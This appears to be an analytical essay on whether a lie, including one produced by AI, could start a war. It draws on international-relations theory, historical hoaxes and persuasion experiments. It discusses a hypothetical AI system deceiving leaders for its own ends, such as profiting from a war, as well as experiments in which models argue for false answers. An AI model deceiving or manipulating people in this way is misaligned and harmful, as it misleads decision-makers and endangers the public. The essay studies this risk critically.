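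Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued that wars tend to be more likely when conditions favour attack. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon, 1997) ranked Jervis's article among the most influential in the field. Fearon's earlier article gives some reasons for caution about the argument. New weapons may make total defeat more likely for whoever attacks, which would discourage attack. Europe's leaders in July 1914 had extreme ideas about the value of striking first, yet they had lived at peace for years with the same armies. Fearon thought that first-strike advantages mostly made other causes of war worse.

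Each side's fear might also increase the other's. B hears that A is frightened, concludes that A may strike, and becomes frightened too, which A then notices. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two players who both understood their predicament could rationally convince themselves to go to war this way. Fearon notes that Robert Powell later argued they could not. If Powell is right, a small hoax can grow into a large scare between rational enemies only if somebody makes a mistake.

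### Why leaders might believe a lie

In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) tried to work out which mistakes leaders make. His central idea is that people fit new information into what they already believe. He cited an experiment in which people looked at playing cards with the colours reversed, such as a red spade. They took longer to recognise these cards than normal ones, and sometimes mistook them for normal cards at first.

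Something similar happened in April 1940, when Britain and Norway detected German ships moving towards Norway. Both expected the ships to try to break out into the Atlantic. The ships' course was consistent with that, but also with an invasion of Norway, which was the actual plan. Jervis argued that people take evidence as proof of their theory even when it would support another theory equally well. A deceiver could exploit this with little forgery by attaching a false explanation to something real, such as a military exercise.

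Jervis also hypothesised that leaders tend to see other states as more hostile, centralised and coordinated than they are. Lies that fit these tendencies might therefore be the most convincing. Leaders might, for example, mistake a fake order from one enemy colonel for the policy of a whole government. The truth about a hoax often comes out in pieces, which could make it less likely to change their minds. Jervis thought that people can more easily keep a belief when contradictory information comes bit by bit, since each piece is small enough to explain away.

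He thought some of this was reasonable, because evidence about other countries' plans is nearly always ambiguous and someone who changed their mind at every new report would be useless. He noted that Churchill, who happened to be right, fitted each Nazi action into his existing beliefs just as Chamberlain did.

Twenty years later, Jervis (1988) asked in *War and Misperception* whether such errors cause wars. He found that misperception accompanies almost every war, but this does not establish that it causes them, because it may also accompany peace, which scholars study much less. He also argued that accurate perception does not always prevent war, since Britain and France would have fought Hitler sooner if they had understood him. He was more willing to blame misperception for the First World War, because the rulers who entered it would probably have made concessions if they had known what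 four years of fighting would bring.

Jervis found nuclear war harder to explain, because both sides know that it would be a catastrophe. He thought it could hardly happen unless at least one side decided that war was unavoidable and that it could only strike first or be struck first. A hoax would then have to persuade leaders that war was unavoidable, which is a much stronger claim than that the enemy is dangerous. Jervis pointed out that even in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of war at no more than 50%, and seems to have meant armed conflict of some kind, not nuclear war.

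The psychology of losses complicates the rule about *L*₁ and *L*₂. Jervis described research in which most people, offered a certain loss of $10 or a 20% chance of losing $55, chose to gamble, although the gamble costs slightly more on average. In the simple model above, waiting is the gamble, so this preference would make leaders hold back. But if they believe that an attack is nearly certain and that striking offers a small hope of escaping unharmed, striking becomes the gamble, and the same preference pushes them to strike. The way a false warning frames the choice could therefore matter as much as how likely it makes an attack seem.

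Leaders can also misjudge countries outside the dispute. In *Misperception and the Causes of War*, Levy (1983) covered errors about the strength and intentions of third states, and traced separate paths from different errors to war, including military overconfidence and pre-emptive strikes. A forged promise of help from an ally might cause overconfidence, since a state that expects powerful support will think it is more likely to win.

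### Wars started by a third party

During the Cold War, strategists worried that a small or new nuclear power might deliberately start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They called this catalytic war, after the chemical catalyst, which starts a reaction but is left unchanged. The obvious method was to explode a bomb and let each superpower blame the other. Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, from the same period, discussed "mischief-inspired" attack along with accidents and false alarms, and recommended forces that could survive a first strike. Such forces bring *L*₁ and *L*₂ in the threshold closer together and give leaders a reason to wait.

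No catalytic nuclear war ever happened, and many considered the idea unworkable. Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argued that it deserved another look. He thought that a third party no longer needs a bomb to start such a war if it can manipulate what nuclear states believe, and that manipulating them is becoming easier than getting a bomb.

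*Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, Johnson's own summary of the article for the Modern War Institute, describes three imaginary cases. In the one that depends most on AI, a state hires hackers to make a deepfake video of a rival's senior commanders planning a surprise attack on another nuclear power. The hackers leak it into that power's intelligence system, which uses AI to collect and analyse material. That power believes the video and strikes the rival. The rival country, which had planned no attack, now fears losing its leaders and its ability to retaliate, so it escalates quickly, while the state that hired the hackers stays out of the conflict.

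In another case, somebody floods social media and open mapping sites with false satellite images of one side's mobile missile launchers on the move. The other side can't tell whether the images are real, its generals press for a decision, and it attacks first. In the last case, somebody launches a cyber operation against two states at once, disguised so that each blames the other. Johnson calls this a "double-sided" attack. In the bargaining model, two moderate errors can add up to one large one, which may explain why such an attack could be effective.

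These are mainly cases of governments or non-state groups using AI to deceive. The steps would be the same if the third party were an AI system acting for itself, but Johnson gives no reason to expect one to do so. The target's own AI could also contribute. Johnson warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An intelligence system that passed on the deepfake with a high confidence score would make the deception more likely to succeed.

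The weak point in Johnson's scenario is that a state starts a nuclear war over a video or some pictures. He makes this more plausible by setting most of the action in an existing crisis, with weapons on alert and little time to decide. He also allows for other endings, in which software exposes the fake or the accused state calls its rival and explains. But he gives no probabilities, and governments would try both remedies at once. In the nearest real event in his article, a fake news story led Pakistan's defence minister to remind Israel that Pakistan also had nuclear weapons, and the episode ended with a denial.

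Johnson later turned the argument into a book, *AI and the Bomb*. A review, Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), called it the most important book on preventing nuclear war in recent years and described its conclusion as dark. The worry is that deterrence assumes leaders act rationally, and manipulated information may leave them unable to do so. This is a good reason to study the danger, but it doesn't show how large the danger is.

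### How often wars start by accident

The historian Geoffrey Blainey thought that leaders mostly go to war deliberately. In *The Causes of War* (1973), he argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. He rejected the claim that Britain and France had blundered into the Seven Years' War through mutual suspicion and reprisals. According to Jervis, Blainey argued that control of North America had been at stake from the beginning and that each side had hoped to win it easily.

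If Blainey is right, a hoax alone will seldom cause a war, because the two states must already have something worth fighting over. But his theory does allow deception to contribute to war, since a forger could create a disagreement about strength. Fearon also thought that Blainey had overstated the case, because two states can agree on who would win and still fight if one misjudges how much the other cares about the dispute.

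The record of pre-emptive wars, in which a state attacks because it thinks an enemy is about to, gives less support to the idea that a hoax could start a war. Dan Reiter, in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), examined the 67 interstate wars from 1816 to 1980 and found that only three, or under 5%, were pre-emptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and the Six-Day War of 1967. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* gives a best estimate of 29% of 79 major wars since Napoleon, but this figure also includes preventive wars, which states fight to avoid being weaker later. The two counts use different lists and definitions, so the difference between them is not a reliable measure of how many wars were preventive. Still, they suggest that fear of decline has started more wars than fear of imminent attack. False information about a rival's future strength may therefore be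 more likely to lead to war than a false warning of attack.

Reiter's count is a limited guide to the future. It covers crises in which nobody could forge a general's voice in a few minutes, and it counts pre-emptive wars but not the false alarms that leaders did not act on. Three cases are also too few to support a precise rate. Even the First World War, one of the three, is an uncertain case, since Jervis doubted that the pressure to strike first was either necessary or sufficient for the fighting to begin.

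It may be impossible to predict which lie would start a war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. On this view, a deceiver can make war more likely but cannot guarantee it. This is a problem for Musk's trading system, which depends on betting the right way.

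### When leaders expect fakes

People adapt to being lied to, so a sensible leader gives less weight to every report when fakes are common. Suppose convincing evidence of an attack turns up in half of all crises in which nobody is planning one. Such evidence is then at most twice as likely when an attack is planned as when none is. By Bayes' rule, it can raise the leader's estimate of the chance of an attack from 5% to only about 10%. That is below the 20% threshold in the earlier example, so the leader waits.

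But the leader would also wait if the evidence were true. A country that has learned to ignore fake warnings may ignore a real one, and its enemies may realize this.

Fake messages can also make true threats less credible. In July 1914, as Fearon recounts, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was honest but had little effect. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", because Russia had every reason to bluff. If German leaders had also had to wonder whether the message came from the minister, they would have had one more excuse to ignore it.

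The possibility of deception also makes reassuring information hard to trust. Jervis mentions a British government of the 1870s that greatly exaggerated Russia's ambitions, and a historian's remark that reading the tsar's private telegrams would have calmed even its most anti-Russian members. But Jervis added that if a state knew its rival could read its private messages, it could use them to deceive, so the rival could not trust what it read.

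If people believe what they expect, as Jervis argued, a suspicious government will find it easier to dismiss a friendly message as fake than a hostile one. Widespread forgeries could therefore make war more likely even if none of them fooled anyone, because frightened governments would have no believable way to say that they are not about to attack.

### What an information attack would need

The theories differ about whom a deceiver would have to fool, and when.

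| Theory | Target | Timing | Existing hostility | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Leaders and planners who estimate the odds and costs of war | Before or during talks, or before a seizure of territory | A dispute valuable enough to be worth a war | Can be long, if only fighting would reveal the truth |
| Pre-emption | Whoever can order a first strike, and those who brief them | The height of a crisis | Fear already close to the threshold | Less than the expected warning time |
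| Misperception | People who already suspect the rival | When something real has happened that the lie can explain | Strong beliefs that the lie appears to confirm | Matters less, because people may not look for contrary evidence |
| Catalytic war | Leaders on one or both sides | A crisis between two armed rivals | Each side ready to blame the other | Too short to trace the source |

Musk's airliner scenario fits none of these theories well. The missile crew that his AI fools cannot declare war. Their mistake would not change either side's chance of winning, and would not by itself persuade a government that an invasion was hours away. It would add to the hostility, which could make a later lie more effective. To turn the crash into a war, the AI would probably have to deceive people higher up as well, while both governments were trying to find out what had happened.

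## Historical cases of lies, hoaxes and war

Governments, militants and hackers used false information in international crises long before AI could help them. War followed in four of the eight cases below. These cases are relevant to only the last two claims in Musk's story, that someone could fool the right people and that fooling them would be enough to start a war. Because people did the deceiving, the cases are mainly evidence about what people could do with AI's help, not about whether an AI system would ever have a reason to want a war.

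### Cause and pretext

A falsehood causes a war if the war would probably not have happened without it. It is a pretext if leaders had already decided to fight and used it to justify that decision. In Middle East Eye's *Qatar blockade*, Marc Owen Jones, who studies disinformation in the Middle East, describes pretexts as newsworthy events designed to win public support for decisions that might otherwise be unpopular.

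Deciding whether a lie was a cause of a war or only a pretext means guessing what would have happened without it, and the answer may depend on whose decision we ask about. The same lie can be a pretext for a president who has already chosen war and a cause of the vote by legislators who might have opposed it had they known the truth. A falsehood can also bring forward a war that was coming anyway.

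### Four wars

In July 1870, a relative of King Wilhelm I of Prussia gave up his claim to the Spanish throne after France objected. At the spa town of Ems, the French ambassador asked Wilhelm to promise that nobody from his family would ever try again. Wilhelm declined, and one of his officials telegraphed an account to the chancellor, Otto von Bismarck. Bismarck believed that only a war with France would bring the southern German states into a united Germany. He shortened the telegram so that a fairly polite refusal read like a snub, and released it to the press on 13 July. France declared war six days later.

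Deception did more to provoke the other side in this war than in the other three. Bismarck did it almost entirely by cutting words from the telegram. But historians usually treat the telegram as the trigger for a war with older causes. France already feared Prussia's growing power, and its leaders badly overrated their own army, which is the kind of mistake that leads to war in Fearon's bargaining model. Bismarck also ran the government that France would be fighting, so he could make sure that nobody in Berlin calmed the dispute.

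The Gleiwitz attack is a much clearer pretext. On the night of 31 August 1939, SS men posing as Poles seized a radio station in Gleiwitz, a German town near the Polish border, and broadcast an anti-German message in Polish. They left the body of a man they had murdered as false evidence of a Polish raid. The SS staged about two dozen similar incidents, after a long press campaign accusing Poland of persecuting ethnic Germans. Germany invaded Poland the next morning.

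Hitler would almost certainly have invaded Poland even if the Gleiwitz raid had gone wrong. He had first ordered the invasion for 26 August, but postponed it. He had told his generals that he would provide a propaganda reason for the war, and that it didn't matter whether anyone found it plausible. When he announced the war, he spoke of Polish attacks in general and didn't mention Gleiwitz. Britain and France declared war on Germany two days after the invasion.

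On 2 August 1964, three North Vietnamese torpedo boats clashed with an American destroyer, the *Maddox*, in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later, the *Maddox* and a second destroyer reported another attack. John Herrick, the commander on the scene, soon expressed doubts about it, but President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam within hours. On 7 August, Congress authorised him to use force without a formal declaration of war, by 416 votes to 0 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate. An internal National Security Agency history, declassified in 2005, concluded that no North Vietnamese vessels had been there on the night of the reported second attack.

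The false report began as a mistake by the crews, who misread their instruments in bad weather. Officials then deceived Congress by presenting the attack as certain. This makes Tonkin the most relevant of the eight cases to AI error. The incident was largely a pretext for the Johnson administration, since American involvement in Vietnam was already growing and officials had drafted a resolution for Congress months before. But it is hard to believe that Congress would have voted almost unanimously, and within three days, if members had known that the second attack was doubtful.

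In 2002 and early 2003, the American and British governments said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. An American-led coalition invaded in March 2003, and inspectors later found no stockpiles. Many officials had believed that Iraq had some, partly because it had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, so Jones oversimplifies in writing that leaders won support for the war by inventing the weapons. The officials did present weak evidence as if it were strong. Iraq truthfully denied having the weapons, but a government that had them would have denied it too.

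Some of the evidence used to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq was fabricated. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball made up a story about mobile germ-weapon laboratories, and somebody forged documents about a uranium deal with Niger. The head of the UN's nuclear inspectors told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that the Niger documents were not authentic. The invasion began less than two weeks later. Historians still disagree about whether the weapons were the main reason for the war or the argument most likely to win support for it. Either way, exposing the Niger forgery did not stop leaders who had other evidence and other reasons to invade.

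### The call to Pakistan's president

On 26 November 2008, gunmen from Pakistan began a three-day attack on Mumbai that killed more than 160 people. Late on 28 November, during the siege, someone telephoned Asif Ali Zardari, Pakistan's president, and claimed to be Pranab Mukherjee, India's foreign minister. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, which broke the story, reported that the caller ignored Zardari's conciliatory language and threatened military action unless Pakistan immediately moved against the people India blamed for the attack.

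Pakistan's air force went on its highest alert, and fighters carrying live ammunition flew over Islamabad. The government sent the air force chief's plane to Delhi to collect its foreign minister, Shah Mehmood Qureshi, although he was already booked on a flight home that evening. A senior security official talked of moving tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. Another official denied that this was panic, saying that war might not have been imminent but Pakistan could not take chances.

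Pakistan also called for help, and Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, tried to telephone the real Mukherjee. For a few hours, her failure to reach him made the lie seem more likely to be true. Rice wondered whether he was avoiding her because India was preparing for war, according to her memoir, as quoted in a history of the crisis by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. When they finally spoke, Mukherjee pointed out that he was in Calcutta, where he was unlikely to be if India were preparing for war. Calm began to return late on Saturday evening, about 24 hours after the hoax call.

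The hoax worked because Zardari's staff skipped their own rules. The rules required them to take down the caller's number and message, consult the foreign ministry and the Indian mission, and then call back. According to Dawn, they did none of this. A year later, Dawn reported that investigators had identified the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant in a Pakistani jail for the murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl. He had used a secret mobile phone with a British SIM card.

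According to the investigators, Sheikh first rang Mukherjee's office and claimed to be Zardari. The operator began checking and said the minister would get back to him. He also tried to reach Rice, but American security checks stopped him. Of the three governments he tried, he succeeded only with the one whose staff had dropped the usual precautions. The investigators said that he also got through to Pakistan's army chief, though the army's spokesman found this unbelievable.

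Some Pakistani officials had blamed India because their caller ID showed a Delhi number. The investigators concluded that the number came from a call the Indian foreign ministry had made to check Sheikh's story. If they were right, these officials took India's attempt at verification as evidence of a threat.

Nobody has settled exactly what happened. Pakistan's information minister insisted that the call came from India's foreign ministry, The Washington Times (2008) reported. Mukherjee said in *Statement by External Affairs Minister, Mr. Pranab Mukherjee* (2008) that he had not called Zardari, and that his only telephone conversation with a Pakistani leader since the attack had been with Qureshi. But one of his officials had told the American embassy that he did call Zardari, and corrected herself two days later, according to diplomatic cables in The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over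 2008 hoax call to Zardari*. The ambassador suspected that the official had seen talking points for a call that never took place.

According to Rice's memoir, as reported by NDTV, Mukherjee told her that Qureshi had taken some stern words the wrong way. Mukherjee recalled saying that Pakistan was "leaving us no choice but to go to war". Qureshi had publicly described the same conversation as cordial. If Rice's memory was accurate, a real warning may have caused some of the alarm that most accounts attribute to the hoax.

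The call is still the strongest evidence here that an outsider with very few resources can frighten a nuclear-armed government. It came when fear was already high, as the theory of pre-emption requires. But Pakistan's leaders did not attack. They raised their defences and asked other governments what was happening, which gave the Americans time to find out.

### A tweet and a fake headline

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers posted a false report on the Twitter account of the Associated Press, the American news agency, that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. Nearly all US markets fell within three minutes, according to a Reuters report in the Daily Maverick, and some traders blamed automatic trading. KQED cited an estimate that the drop briefly reduced the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, by $136.5 billion.

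The agency disclosed the hack within ten minutes, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013), and the president's spokesman said the president was fine. Share prices recovered almost as fast as they had fallen. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* reported that the false report had never appeared on the agency's news wire, so subscribing newsrooms could easily check it. American prosecutors later charged members of the Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported Syria's government. The prosecutors alleged that the hackers had tricked email users into giving away their passwords, CTV News reported.

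There is no sign that the tweet brought any country closer to war. Anyone with the authority to order a military response could quickly find out whether there had been an explosion at the White House. The tweet does show that a single false sentence from a trusted account can move a market before people have time to check it. This weakens Musk's example, because a trading system that had bet on a fall could have made its profit in three minutes, without starting a war or losing anything when the truth came out.

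The nuclear warning by Pakistan's defence minister, which Johnson mentioned in his article on catalytic war, also began with an amateurish fake. In December 2016, the website AWD News ran a headline in which the "Israeli Defense Minister" threatened to destroy Pakistan in a nuclear attack if it sent ground troops to Syria. Pakistan's minister, Khawaja Asif, responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that his country had nuclear weapons too.

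Asif had missed some obvious signs that the story was fake. It quoted Moshe Ya'alon, who, as Dunya News pointed out, had resigned as Israel's defence minister that May. Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016) noted that the story's opening paragraph contradicted its headline. Israel's defence ministry replied on Twitter the next day that Ya'alon had never made the statement attributed to him.

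The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, uses the episode to show that false information can fool national decision-makers as well as the public. The episode supports that point well, but it is poor evidence that a fake story could start a nuclear war. Asif wrote a tweet, and there is no sign that either country prepared its forces. Pakistan and Israel are also thousands of kilometres apart and were not in a military crisis with each other. A similar story about India in the week of the Mumbai attack would have been far more dangerous.

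### Qatar, seven weeks before Musk's speech

Just after midnight on 24 May 2017, the website of Qatar's state news agency reported a speech by the emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad al-Thani. In it, he supposedly praised the Palestinian group Hamas and called Iran an "Islamic power". Qatar's government said that hackers had made up the quotations and that it sent out a warning within 45 minutes. Saudi state outlets kept broadcasting the quotations. On 5 June, Saudi Arabia, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Egypt broke off relations with Qatar and closed their land, sea and air borders to it. They later issued 13 demands, including the closure of the television network Al Jazeera.

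This is the closest historical match to what Musk described. Someone broke into a network and used a genuine official channel to publish false quotes attributed to a head of state, and a major international crisis followed. The day after Musk spoke, The Washington Post reported that American intelligence officials blamed the UAE. Senior members of the UAE government had discussed the plan on 23 May, according to the report, which appeared in The Independent as *UAE hacked Qatari government sites, sparking regional upheaval*. The American officials didn't know whether the UAE had done the hacking itself or paid someone else.

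The UAE denied any involvement, and that report's case against it relies on anonymous officials. In June, CNN had cited other unnamed American officials who suspected Russian hackers, according to al-bab's *Robots and Russians* (2017). Whoever was responsible, the operation looks well prepared. Qatari investigators said that the hackers had installed their file in April. Jones found that many automated accounts had helped an Arabic hashtag calling Qatar the treasury of terrorism to trend on Twitter four days before the false story. About a fifth of the accounts using a later hashtag were anti-Qatar bots. Bots of this kind amplify a campaign whose goals people have set.

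Jones calls the hack a pretext, and the timing supports him. The four governments imposed the blockade twelve days after Qatar had said that the quotations were fake, so an honest misunderstanding cannot explain it. If the UAE did order the hack, it knew from the start that the quotations were fake. Three of the governments had accused Qatar of much the same things in 2013. The story gave all four an excuse to act on an old quarrel, which correcting the story could not settle.

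It is uncertain how close the crisis came to war. That September, the emir of Kuwait, who was mediating, said at a press conference with President Donald Trump that "we have stopped any military action" (White House transcript). The four states replied that they had never considered any (The National, *Quartet says military action against Qatar was never considered*). The Qatar Tribune, which as a Qatari newspaper has an obvious interest in the matter, later repeated a claim in Foreign Policy magazine that Trump had rejected a Saudi proposal to invade on 6 June. The Washington Times (2018) reported that American officials called a similar story, in which Secretary of State Rex Tillerson had prevented an invasion, "highly questionable".

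*Political Warfare with Other Means* (Chua, 2018) described the hack as one part of a campaign of diplomatic, economic and military pressure. If the four states wanted to isolate Qatar, they failed. Kuwait and Oman kept their ties with Qatar. Turkey and Iran sent food, and Turkey reinforced its base in Qatar to deter a Saudi attack. The blockade lasted until January 2021.

### Insiders, outsiders and missing cases

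Governments that already wanted a confrontation carried out most of the successful deceptions. Bismarck and Hitler wanted wars, and four governments were ready to act on the attack on Qatar's news agency, whoever was behind it. In the Tonkin and Iraq cases, officials exaggerated doubtful evidence to support policies they already favoured. Outsiders (a prisoner, some hackers and a disreputable website) were responsible for the other three cases, and the alarm they caused faded within about a day, once someone checked.

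Unlike an outsider, a government can repeat a false claim after others have denied it, keep contrary evidence secret and give orders to an army. Curveball is a partial exception, because he was an outsider whose lie became part of the official case for a war. He succeeded by telling intelligence agencies a story that fitted what they already suspected.

An AI system deceiving people for its own ends would normally start as an outsider. Its best chance might be to do what Curveball did and offer false evidence to a government already inclined to fight. But the more inclined that government was, the less difference the AI would make. The cases give more reason to worry about people using AI to deceive, since a government that wants a pretext could use AI to make one.

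These eight cases cannot show how often deception leads to war, because they were chosen for being famous, and hoaxes that fail quietly leave no record. If Sheikh had rung only the Indian operator, probably nobody would have heard of him as a hoaxer. Leaving out these failures makes hoaxes look more dangerous than they are. The cases may also leave out hoaxes that succeeded, which would make hoaxes look less dangerous. If an outsider once started a war with a perfect forgery, historians may still think the provocation was real.

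Even without those problems, there would be too few cases. Suppose the three outsider hoaxes were a random sample of all such hoaxes. None led to war, but if 63% of outsider hoaxes did, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing three in a row that did not:

(1 − 0.63)³ ≈ 0.05

A reliable estimate of how often hoaxes cause wars would need a list of every serious attempt, including those that someone such as a switchboard operator stopped. Reiter could count pre-emptive wars because historians have lists of wars, but there is no such list of hoaxes.

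## Experiments on AI persuasion, impersonation and deception

Unlike historians, experimenters can count failed deceptions as well as successful ones. They can also measure an AI persuader's effect by comparing people who talked to it with people who did not. Since 2025 several groups have run such experiments, some with tens of thousands of participants. In most of them the researchers chose what the AI system should argue, so the results are relevant to AI-assisted deception but are weak evidence about whether an AI system would set out to deceive anyone by itself.

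### How far a chatbot can move opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies. Nearly 77,000 adults in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which were instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. The conversations raised agreement by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no such conversation. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o raised it by nearly 12 points.

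Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

Opinions about famous politicians moved less. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an article from the American think tank AEI, reported that about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was still roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. About a third of the effect lasted more than a month, according to a summary of the original study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

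Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. The most effective was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. Extra training also helped. The researchers had a free model, small enough to run on a laptop, write a dozen candidate replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. A propagandist could therefore do without the most advanced models, although the second model in this experiment was a version of GPT-4o.

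An AI fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional human fact-checkers. But the settings that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

The false claims seem to have been a by-product of producing so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. It wasn't noticeably less persuasive either, which would be enough for a propagandist who wants to spread a falsehood. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) pointed out that arguments made only of accurate claims can also mislead by what they leave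 out.

There is little evidence that AI is most dangerous when it tailors its arguments to each target, though many people expect this. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received a short profile of the participant, with details such as age, education and politics. When GPT-4 had the profile, the odds that a participant would end up closer to its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who had no profile.

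The study's best-known figure, that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, is the same result expressed as a probability (1.812 ÷ 2.812 = 0.644). It excludes cases where GPT-4 and the human debaters were equally persuasive, so it does not mean that GPT-4 persuaded 64% of the people it debated.

In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected a calculation error and reported, in *Author Correction* (2026), that the difference between GPT-4 with the profile and GPT-4 without it was not statistically significant. In Hackenburg's much larger study, personal information added about 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. Both studies used crude profiles, though, and neither tested anything like an intelligence service's file on a foreign minister, which would contain far more.

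### Models against paid human persuaders

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who were paid to persuade, since a chatbot might beat unpaid people only because they were unmotivated. Quiz takers answered ten questions, each with two possible answers, and earned money for being right. A partner, either Claude or a paid human, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might be unhelpful.

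This quiz experiment is closer to Musk's fear than the political experiments are, because the questions had true answers and the persuader sometimes had to argue for a false one. People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right. They got 62% right when a human argued for the wrong answer, and 55% when Claude did.

But Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on. It began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point of that lead with each question. The decline was clear only when it argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers who remained at least 80% sure of the right answer despite Claude's arguments followed its advice less often afterwards, 60% of the time instead of 73%. The researchers found no such drop for human partners. An AI might therefore struggle to mislead the same general for weeks, though this decline would not affect an AI that needed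 only a single lie.

The strongest recent evidence is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI models against online workers, the top performers in a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

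| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The AI's lead seems to come from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write short replies at a human pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. Much of the lead might disappear in a telephone call, where 294 words take about two minutes to say and a human opponent does not have to type, but the AI would still argue about as well as a champion debater.

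Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (r = 0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

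### From agreeing to acting

A leader who agrees with an argument may still not act on it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could persuade people to act, using real petitions on subjects that included nuclear disarmament. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Talking to an AI model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first of two experiments and by 19.7 in the second.

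The models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Of the eight strategies, supplying facts about the issue changed opinions the most but increased signatures the least. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

In the historical cases, too, deception led to war mostly where a government was already inclined to fight. Nobody has shown that the petition result applies to cabinets. If it does, it would be easier for an AI system to get a hawkish minister to act than to make a cautious one hawkish.

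In the contest with professional canvassers, participants could also give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving. Donating part of a pound and signing a petition are real actions, but they take very little money or effort.

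### What a few points mean

A ten-point shift on these scales is an average. It could mean that everyone moved ten points, or that one person in five moved 50 points and the rest did not move. It doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides. Even a small average shift across a large population could matter in a close election, or in a campaign to make a country more hostile to its neighbour.

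An order to attack depends on a few particular people, and the average response of thousands of strangers is a poor guide to how those few would react. Responses also vary between populations. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants in India responded differently from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. Generals probably differ from paid survey participants at least as much as participants in different countries differ from each other.

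Most of these experiments also measured opinions about policy, whereas a leader in a crisis has to judge a fact, such as whether the enemy is about to attack. The leader in the earlier example strikes when the chance of an attack seems higher than 20%. If a conversation added ten percentage points to that estimate, a leader who started at 15% would strike, but one who started at 5% would still wait. The experiments do not show that AI could add those ten points, because an agreement score is not a probability, but the example suggests why a modest effect might be harmless in one month and disastrous in another.

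A minister also has advisers, intelligence reports and colleagues who have heard different arguments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans*, the AI's lead over human persuaders was a little smaller among people who knew more about the issue, but it did not vanish. Senior officials can be persuaded by good arguments too, but the experiments don't show how easily, and they tested only people who had already agreed to talk to a model. As Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note, passwords and identity checks may keep a persuasive AI system from reaching its targets.

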